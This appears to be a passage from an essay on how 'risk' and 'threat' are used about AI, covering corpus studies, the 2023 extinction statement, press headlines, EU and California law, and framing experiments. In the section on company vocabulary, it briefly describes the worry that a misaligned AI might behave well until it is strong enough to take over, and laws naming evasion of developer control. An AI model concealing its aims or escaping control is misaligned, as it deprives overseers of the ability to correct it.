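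According to Bondi and Nocella's summary, Hardy and Colombini (2011) also found that "risk" is mainly negative in a corpus of contemporary American English, with strong links to medicine, especially in magazines and academic writing. Hardy and Colombini looked for exceptions in phrases such as "good risk", "a risk worth taking" and "worth the risk", but these did not change their conclusion.

Phrases such as "worth the risk" and "a good risk" involve the possible gain in Fillmore and Atkins's frame, but that gain doesn't make "risk" a positive word. People say that a trip was worth the trouble or the money, but not that it was worth the sunshine, because "worth" introduces what someone gives up or puts up with. In "worth the risk", the good thing is what the person hopes to gain, and the risk is what they accept in order to get it. To a bank, a "good risk" is a borrower who will probably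 repay the loan, so "good" means that lending to them carries little risk.

Finance, gambling and adventure are where risk is most likely to appear as something people enjoy or seek out. Ädel and Östman (2025), in *Positive and negative risk in adventure tourism discourse*, studied 12,000 words from Adrenaline Hunter, a website that sold snowmobile rides, dog sledding and similar trips in the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland. The advertisements combine possible harm with the promise of a reward. They mention temperatures of −30°C and huskies that love to run, then reassure the customer with expert guides and warm suits. Ädel and Östman argue that linguists have neglected this positive side of risk, and that a trip with no possible harm would not count as an adventure.

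But the word "risk" never occurs in the advertisements, so they are evidence that people can enjoy risk, not that they find the word attractive. The sample of 12,000 words is too small to show that the advertisers avoided the word because it would put customers off. Even in news about Covid-19, the noun appeared only about five to nine times in that many words, so it could easily be missing from a travel website by chance. The advertisements also show a limit of corpus searches in general, since a linguist who searched for "risk" would never have found them.

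### What comes to mind

People make different associations when asked directly. In the Small World of Words, an online project, volunteers see a word and type the first words that come to mind. Li and colleagues report that the most common responses to "risk" include "danger", "game", "reward", "gamble", "chance" and "money". These responses cover both danger and the hope of winning something, and diabetes is not among them.

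Li and colleagues trust the books more than quick responses, because books record the situations in which people choose to call something a risk, while a quick response may depend on how common a word is or how it sounds. But they concede that writers rarely state what everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow. If everybody knows that people take risks in the hope of gain, writers may seldom mention the gain, and a corpus would make "risk" look more negative than it is in people's minds.

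Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, prefer word associations to texts, citing earlier research in which associations predicted people's judgments better. They asked a nationally representative online sample of 1,205 Germans for five words they associated with "risk" and then five more for each of those. They sorted the first responses into five groups by the further words each had prompted, and compared the results with English and Dutch responses from the Small World of Words.

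| Group | Examples | English | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | money, profit, fun | 37.9% | 30.4% | 15.6% |
| Threat | danger, fear, loss | 29.6% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Investment | shares, stock exchange | 14.8% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| Analysis | decision, trade-off | 9.5% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Activity | driving, smoking | 8.2% | 16.2% | 23.1% |

English speakers gave more words from the "Fortune" group than from the "Threat" group, while German and Dutch speakers did the reverse. The English figure somewhat overstates the hope of gain, because "Fortune" also includes words such as "health", "occupation" and "children" that people may associate with loss. More than half of the Germans' first responses belonged to "Threat", and "Fortune" overtook it only at the fourth word. People may think of the danger at once and of the reward a little later, so a reader skimming a headline may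 think only of the danger.

The word "risk" also has different associations for different people. Women and older Germans gave more words from the "Threat" group, while men and younger Germans gave more from the "Fortune" group. People who gave more "Fortune" words also described themselves as more willing to take risks. A statement that AI "poses risks" might therefore remind some people of a gamble and others of an accident. But Wulff and Mata's participants responded to "risk" on its own, not to a phrase such as "extinction risk", which leaves much less room for thoughts of profit.

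### "Threat" in pandemic news

Linguists have studied "threat" far less than "risk". Before starting their own study, Bondi and Nocella reviewed the research and found many studies of fear and threatening language but hardly any of the noun "threat" itself. They compared the two nouns in the Coronavirus Corpus, a collection of 1.82 billion words from online newspapers and magazines in 20 English-speaking countries. "Risk" was more common in every month of 2020 and 2021, but the gap varied a good deal. The monthly counts below are per million words.

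| Month | "Risk" | "Threat" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 734 | 268 | 2.7 |
| March 2020 | 477 | 224 | 2.1 |
| August 2020 | 563 | 125 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 623 | 118 | 5.3 |
| December 2021 | 574 | 174 | 3.3 |

"Threat" was most common when the virus was new, and its use fell by more than half in six months. It rose again in December 2021, just after scientists identified the Omicron variant. This would make sense if journalists call a danger a threat while it is unfamiliar and a risk once people have learned to live with it. However, the counts include every use of the nouns, and only about half of the "threat" sentences that Bondi and Nocella sampled were about the pandemic. Many of the others were about politics, elections and war. Use of "threat" also rose in January 2021, the month of the attack on the US Capitol, and that rise may have had little to do with the virus.

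In February 2021, 132 of the sampled "risk" sentences were about the pandemic, and 92 of those contained "at risk" or a similar phrase, usually about a vulnerable group such as the elderly. "Threat" appeared mostly in sentences where the virus "poses a threat" to people or to public health. Writers called the threat "global", "imminent" or "deadly", among other things, and one called it "existential".

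In a less common pattern, people face, tackle or eliminate the threat. This pattern accounted for 6 of the 94 pandemic sentences with "threat" in February 2021 and 22 of 103 in December, when vaccines and boosters had given people more to do. Bondi and Nocella connect it with the metaphor of a war against the virus. The pattern is some evidence against Biasini and Mergier's suggestion that thinking in terms of threat leaves people unable to act, although those acting were often politicians and medical professionals. Writers also described measures that "reduce" or "minimise" the risk, so either noun can be used to describe a practical response.

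Bondi and Nocella adopt Battistelli and Galantino's view that "threat" implies ill intent, but their own examples count against it, since a virus has no intentions. During the pandemic, journalists called the virus a threat thousands of times, presumably without expecting readers to think it meant them harm. Readers could understand "AI is a threat" just as loosely. But many people have seen films in which a computer has intentions of its own, so the pandemic coverage doesn't show how they would take the word when it refers to AI.

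### The threat dictionary

To measure threatening language as a whole, a larger project by Choi, Shrestha and colleagues, *When danger strikes* (2022), built a "threat dictionary" of 240 words that people often use when they write about threats. Their software searched Twitter, Wikipedia and randomly chosen websites for words that often occur near "threat" and similar terms. The list includes "attack", "crisis", "toxic", "suffer" and "unstable" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Threatening Language Can Be Contagious. This New Tool Tracks Its Spread*, 2022). The words can describe anything from a war to a family quarrel.

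The researchers then applied the list to American newspapers from 1900 to 2020. Threatening language became less common overall, but it surged during major wars and after the government declared natural disasters. These results suggest that the list measures roughly what it should. Two of the researchers, Gelfand and Choi, wrote in Project Syndicate that the trend may turn upwards in the next 20 years, but Research Live (2023) warned readers to treat this forecast with caution.

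More threatening language predicted lower daily stock returns, fewer patents, higher presidential approval ratings and more hostility to immigrants. Gelfand and Choi interpret this as a sign that societies "tighten" under threat, imposing stricter rules and punishing violations more severely. If so, people frightened by warnings about AI might accept strong regulation but also become less tolerant in general.

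"Predicted" has only a statistical meaning here. The paper's summary uses the weaker phrase "coincide with" to relate threat levels to the other changes. When a war breaks out, newspapers use more words like "attack", share prices fall and support for the president rises, but the changes in share prices and support could happen whatever words journalists chose.

The finding closest to individual readers comes from tweets about Covid-19, where each additional word from the dictionary was associated with an 18% higher expected rate of retweets. Threatening words may make people share a message, or people may share alarming news, which is hard to write without such words. The figure also covers the whole dictionary, not "threat" in particular, so a campaigner who changed "AI risk" to "AI threat" in a post would have no reason to expect 18% more retweets.

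## The words that governments, AI companies, campaigners and the press use about AI

Large text collections show how thousands of writers use "risk" and "threat", mostly without much thought. People who speak about AI for governments, companies and campaigns often choose their words deliberately, and some have explained why.

### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

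The sentence doesn't mention who creates the risk, and "mitigating" has no subject, so the work could fall to governments, companies or scientists. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter that included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In that question, "risk" is a verb and "we" are the people taking the risk. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter, but few came from the leading AI laboratories. The grammar probably had little effect on who signed, because the letter also called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Still, an executive could sign the later sentence without admitting to any part in creating the risk.

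Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity also had a second purpose. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help them start.

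The press release doesn't explain why the Center wrote "extinction" and not "existential risk". When the Center announced the statement on an online forum, in *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), it used the insiders' abbreviation "x-risk" and hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Readers understand "extinction" without an explanation, but the word leaves out the permanent dictatorships that Ord and Greaves would count as existential risks, though few newspaper readers would have thought of those.

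A pandemic or nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction. The statement only ranks priorities, and doesn't claim that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are equally likely or equally bad. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war also suggest different kinds of harm. In Battistelli and Galantino's scheme, a natural pandemic is a "danger", because nobody intends it, while a nuclear attack is a "threat". Hendrycks argued for preparing early by pointing out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before Covid-19, and he cited countries' past cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as evidence that they could cooperate again. Roose reported that, a week earlier, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the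 International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How "risk" became "threat" in the news

Several news organisations kept "risk" in the headline but used "threat" elsewhere. Roose's first sentence in the *New York Times* said industry leaders were warning that AI "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity". Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, an ABC News report, opened with "the threat of mass extinction". This is a larger claim than the signatories made, since biologists use "mass extinction" for the loss of a great many species. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on 'Risk of Extinction'* had the label "EXISTENTIAL THREAT" beside its headline.

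Others put the new word, "threat", in the headline. Bova (2023) left both "risk" and "extinction" out of the title *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Two versions of what is clearly the same agency story have nearly identical headlines. The Associated Press used *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), while KSL used *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. The change comes close to an accidental experiment on wording, but nobody measured how readers responded.

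"Threatens extinction" leaves out the idea of probability in "raises risk of extinction". It need not suggest hostility, since clouds can threaten rain. Nor is the change really a misquotation, since the press release itself cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI "threatens humanity's future", and in it Hendrycks mentioned "the risk that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". His phrase fits Webler's definitions, in which the threat is the source of harm and the risk is the chance of it. A reporter who had used "risk" in the headline may simply have wanted a different word for the first line.

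Scholars also replace "risk" with "threat". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) criticises how people talk about existential risk from AI, yet its summary of the statement changes "societal-scale risks" to "societal-scale threats".

Seven articles from two days can't show how often journalists write "threat" about AI. They also can't show how readers reacted to the words that writers and editors chose. Similarly, laws and official names can show that a government prefers a term but not that the term changes anyone's mind.

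### "Systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" in law

Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates "systemic risk", a term better known from banking, where it means the risk that one bank's failure could bring down others.

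The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they have foreseeable bad effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the businesses that build on a model to the customers who use their products. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it, a threshold that measures the model's size rather than any harm.

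This definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to sort job applications, and it turns down qualified people because of their ethnic origin. Nobody dies, but the effect on fundamental rights might be large enough to count as a systemic risk. A model that its developer can no longer control might also count. "Systemic risk" therefore covers concerns from both AI ethics and AI safety.

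The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

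Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes the uncertainty about what these models might do into law, as a flexible and unclear category, rather than resolving it. The term "systemic risk" is so broad that a company can't easily tell in advance what it includes, and neither can a citizen who reads that a chatbot poses it.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. According to a final-stage bill analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the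 law firm Goodwin, describes these as helping someone create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that is already public.

Fifty people is a low threshold for a catastrophe compared with the others. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions starts at 10 million deaths. An earlier California State Assembly analysis gives the figure in the bill as 100 people, so legislators halved the threshold during negotiations. They were deciding when a company should have duties to the public, so they didn't need to settle what "catastrophe" means in ordinary English.

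The "single incident" rule in California's definition matters as much as the number. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody would meet the definition, but the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes could end in an existential catastrophe without including any incident that does.

Both laws treat AI in the way Corry associates with risk, because they require companies to maintain permanent procedures rather than defeat an enemy. Under the EU Code, companies have to repeat their assessments and safeguards until each risk is "acceptable", a word people rarely apply to threats.

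### What the companies write

These laws also influence the companies' own vocabulary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to between five and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies, assesses and reduces "catastrophic risks". Companies that sign the EU Code also commit to a framework, which must cover "systemic risks", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company active in both places therefore needs both terms. When "catastrophic risk" appears in its framework, readers can't tell whether the company preferred the phrase or took it from the statute.

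Some people who worry about extinction complain that "catastrophic" hides what they are worried about. They point out that the word could also describe a bank losing $500 million. They have accused Anthropic in particular of using "catastrophic" throughout its website and papers while avoiding "extinction" and hardly ever using "existential". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did sign the 2023 statement, which used the word "extinction".

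The complaint is partly justified under SB 53, since a company can discuss "catastrophic risk" without revealing whether it means 51 injuries or eight billion deaths. But people who use the term aren't always trying to play down the danger. The Center for AI Safety, which put "extinction" in its statement, also helped to draft SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor rejected. Bareis and colleagues quote the bill's aim as reducing the risk of "catastrophic harms" from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Lawmakers have a practical reason to prefer the lower threshold, because a court could hear a case about 51 victims but not one about human extinction.

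Defenders of "catastrophic" also find it more believable, and like being able to discuss safety without first winning an argument about extinction. They add that an AI system too weak to cause a large disaster is probably too weak to wipe out humanity, so work on one danger should help with the other. Critics reply that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. There would then be no smaller catastrophe to learn from, and a company that watched only for smaller catastrophes could miss the larger danger. SB 53 partly meets this objection by listing evasion of the developer's control, but only where it could lead to enough deaths, injuries or damage to meet the law's threshold.

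### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department would handle.

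Ministers were less clear about whether anything had changed. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change" and describes a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. It also announces a new team to study criminal misuse. The UK Parliament written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) presents the new name as a better description of priorities the team had "always focussed on".

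Critics saw the new name as a sign of a change in policy. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, as saying the government "appears to be pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". For people in AI ethics, the explicit exclusion of bias may have mattered more than the new name, since the government could have excluded bias and kept the word "safety".

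"Security" brings to mind an attacker, which suits most of Kyle's examples. In the press release, Kyle spoke of "the threat of those who would look to use this technology against us". The threat there is people who would use AI to do harm, which is how Battistelli and Galantino would use "threat". The new name suits accidents and misaligned systems less well, but Kyle's letter still included them, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves". Someone who knew only the institute's new name could easily think it had stopped studying loss of control.

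### "Super Intelligence" in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). US federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which they "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

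The White House argued that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", and that today's systems do far more than people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), less flatteringly described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Both explanations could be true. Trump later qualified his praise slightly, saying in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

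The order gives a new name to an existing legal category. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Existing laws and contracts keep the old wording, but the order also told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition.

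The AI industry and safety researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition, a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field. People who warn of extinction usually have this kind of system in mind. Under the order, the government now uses the same word for all AI, including software that nobody fears.

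That creates a problem for campaigners. In the week that Giella wrote about the order, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders presumably meant future systems that outperform people, but in the executive branch's vocabulary a ban on Super Intelligence would include film recommendations. A listener who has heard officials use the term for chatbots might find the proposal absurd without disagreeing with what Sanders meant. Readers can tell the two terms apart because the industry usually writes one word and the order writes two, but they sound the same in speech.

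The new term has not spread evenly. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", yet Giella found that federal pages mixed the two terms. A State Department page on a supply-chain agreement introduced the agreement as an effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times. The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. Congressman Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. Americans may now be able to guess a speaker's politics from the name they use for the technology, which would make it harder for anyone testing the phrase to separate the effect of its meaning from that of its political associations.

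### How much of the discussion is existential

The headlines of May 2023 came from an unusual day, so they don't show how much AI coverage concerns extinction. To find out, researchers would have to take a large sample of articles, define what counts as an existential theme, and have at least two people classify each article independently. Two studies used similar methods on related questions.

For their review of academic papers, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024 for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 papers after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

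A review of papers on existential risk from AI found that many describe AI as a rival to humans and some define it by consciousness or self-awareness, while few consider the power of the companies that build it. The phrase "existential risk" doesn't mention an agent, but these papers often present the machine as one. Readers could therefore take "AI risk" to mean much the same as "AI threat". The review can't show what share of all writing about AI concerns existential risk, because it selected papers on that theme. The reviewers are also firm critics who regard much of the field as speculative, and a more sympathetic team might have classified some of the same passages differently.

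For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people commonly tell about AI. The scholars, who came from fields including computing, literature and education, thought these stories went to extremes. The positive ones treated AI as a magical solution to political problems. The negative ones were either "existentially spectacular", with machines that overtake humanity, or "individually threatening", with machines that endanger a person's job or safety. The scholars blamed the media, science fiction and technology companies, all of which profit from attention.

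The split between spectacular and individual danger resembles the later argument over extinction and immediate harms, and scholars saw it more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. But Chubb and colleagues say they studied experts' beliefs about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves. Those experts may remember the dramatic articles and forget the hundreds about new phones and share prices.

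### Whether anyone has securitised AI

A warning about survival securitises AI only if its audience also accepts extraordinary measures. The 2023 statement describes a danger to humanity's survival but says only that reducing it should be "a global priority". That could mean emergency powers or a larger research budget, and the signatories didn't have to agree on which.

The British renaming, by contrast, combined the language of security with ordinary measures. Kyle used the word "security" at a security conference, on behalf of a state, which is close to the situation Wæver had in mind. The measures were more research, testing of models, a team to work with the Home Office on crime, and an agreement with Anthropic to promote economic growth. The same press release announced a plan to increase the use of AI, which suggests that the government did not think its survival was at stake.

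Sanders came much nearer to the full pattern by declaring AI a "national emergency" and asking Congress for a pause and a ban, but he lacked an audience that agreed. Policymakers had been moving the other way, at least on extinction. According to the 2025 Brookings commentary, governments discussed AI safety at their international meetings in 2023 and 2024 but turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. The commentary uses "existential risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably and, whichever term it uses, recommends spending most effort on more urgent problems.

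## Experiments on framing, from medical choices to nuclear power and nanotechnology

Nobody measured how readers reacted when editors changed "risk" to "threat", but psychologists have compared the effects of different wordings for more than forty years, mostly on questions of medicine, money and politics. Their experiments show how much wording can change people's responses, and when it has very little effect.

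### The disease problem

The most famous framing experiment is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

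| Version | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die. The gamble also has the same expected result as the certain option:

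Expected survivors = (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200

Expected deaths = (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400

Most people avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about deaths. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors should have no preference, while someone who dislikes gambling with lives can reasonably prefer the certain option, but should do so in both versions.

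Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels bigger than that between gaining $110 and $120. The wording "200 people will be saved" prompts readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "400 people will die" prompts them to start from no deaths and count losses.

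Tversky and Kahneman later put numbers on this, which Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, reproduces. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the options come out as follows:

Saving 200 for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

A 1/3 chance of saving 600: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

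Losing 400 for certain: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438

A 2/3 chance of losing 600: 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418

The certain option has the higher value when the outcomes are framed as gains, and the gamble has the higher value when they are framed as losses. The figure of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It multiplies both of the losing options equally, so it doesn't cause the reversal. The reversal comes from the exponent, which reflects that 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. People will therefore risk the larger loss for a chance of avoiding any deaths.

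Wording can also sway medical choices. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of living for five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. When the results were given as numbers of survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. The doctors were no less susceptible than the others. The difference between 90 and 100 survivors evidently seems smaller than the difference between 10 deaths and none.

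### How well the result has held up

To compare experiments, researchers often use a standard measure of the difference between two groups, Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores and s is the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Kühberger's review collects several estimates for experiments like the disease problem.

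| Evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis from 1998: over 100 studies, about 30,000 people | 0.31 |
| Updated meta-analysis from 2018, corrected for unpublished results | 0.52 |
| Many Labs replication project | 0.60 |
| Survey in 49 countries, over 100,000 people | 0.61 (on a similar measure, Cohen's h) |

Journals prefer striking results, so a meta-analysis of published studies often exaggerates an effect. In this case, correcting for this bias made the estimate larger. The Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), avoided the bias by counting every result. It repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was one of the ten that replicated consistently.

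Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 result was nevertheless unusually strong. On the measure used in the 49-country survey, it comes to about 1.05. A meta-analysis of more than 40 similar experiments found that 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment. Kühberger also describes a project by DeKay and colleagues (2022), who replaced the human lives with money, animals or crops and varied the numbers, the probabilities and the layout. The effect survived nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 points. According to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

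Readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. When the political scientist James Druckman described the certain option in full, as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the effect disappeared, although some of it seems to survive full descriptions in larger samples. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than the gamble. When the wording was changed to "exactly 200", the effect disappeared.

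If readers can disagree about what a phrase as plain as "200 people will be saved" means, an experimenter who compares "existential risk" with another term should also ask participants what they thought each term meant.

### Labels on beef, and other small changes

Replacing "AI risk" with "AI threat" is more like attribute framing than the disease problem, because readers aren't choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. In attribute framing, a label describes one feature of a thing in a good or bad light. Minced beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat, but people think better of it when it is described as lean. The usual explanation is that positive labels call up pleasant associations and negative labels unpleasant ones. "Threat" could affect how people see AI in the same way, though unlike "20% fat", it also changes the meaning.

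Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food labelling, which found an average effect of 0.47. The effect was large for attitudes (0.82) but close to zero for what people intended to do (0.05). A shopper may think less well of beef labelled "20% fat" and still buy it. Similarly, people might rate a "threat" from AI as worse than a "risk" in a questionnaire but be no more willing to write to a politician.

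Experience with the product also weakens the effect. People who are allowed to taste the food respond less to the label, or not at all. If this carries over to AI, wording will probably affect daily chatbot users less than it would have in 2020, when few people had tried a chatbot. But people have no experience of human extinction, so using chatbots may make them less susceptible to alarming words about chatbots while their views of future systems still depend on the words used.

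Effects are smaller still when a message describes the consequences of following or ignoring advice. "If you use sunscreen, you'll keep your skin healthy" and "If you don't use sunscreen, you'll damage your skin" give the same advice, one in terms of gain and the other in terms of loss. In earlier meta-analyses, the difference in persuasiveness was about 0.10. In a later one on environmentally friendly shopping, twelve studies favoured the positive version and ten the negative. The large effect in the disease problem is therefore no reason to expect one whenever a campaigner switches between hopeful and gloomy wording.

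### Stressing one consideration over another

Kühberger reports one count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007. About 60% studied emphasis framing, in which the versions stress different considerations, and only about 20% studied equivalent descriptions. Many of these papers use the definition Robert Entman gave in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), that framing is choosing what to emphasise in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. None of the three sentences about AI compared earlier offers a remedy.

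Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, express the process as a sum. A person's attitude A to something depends on how good or bad it seems in each respect, v, and on how much weight, w, each respect gets:

A = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Suppose someone rates AI at +6 for medical research and −8 for the chance of a catastrophe. If they give these ratings weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their attitude is 4.2 − 2.4 = +1.8, or mildly favourable. Reading an article about catastrophe might shift the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, making their attitude 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4. They now oppose AI, though they have learnt nothing new and changed neither rating. In practice, an article usually introduces new considerations as well as shifting the weights. If a reader had never heard that AI might cause extinction, the experimenter can't easily tell which of these effects changed the reader's mind.

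Chong and Druckman open with a survey by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault in which people were asked whether a hate group should be free to hold a political rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence". Changing a few words made a 40-point difference, but the two openings raise quite different considerations, and the survey had no version that began "Given the threat of violence".

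The average effect is more modest. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political subjects and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The same gap between opinion and action appeared with the food labels.

### Time and competition

Most framing experiments measure opinions minutes after people read the text. Some researchers have measured them again later, with varying results. In *Getting Real*, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) tested the effect of a news article again after a day, a week or two weeks. They found that it could last the full two weeks, mainly among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found faster decay. When people read opposing arguments at different times, most gave more weight to the latest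 one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed a firm opinion at the start were more likely to keep it.

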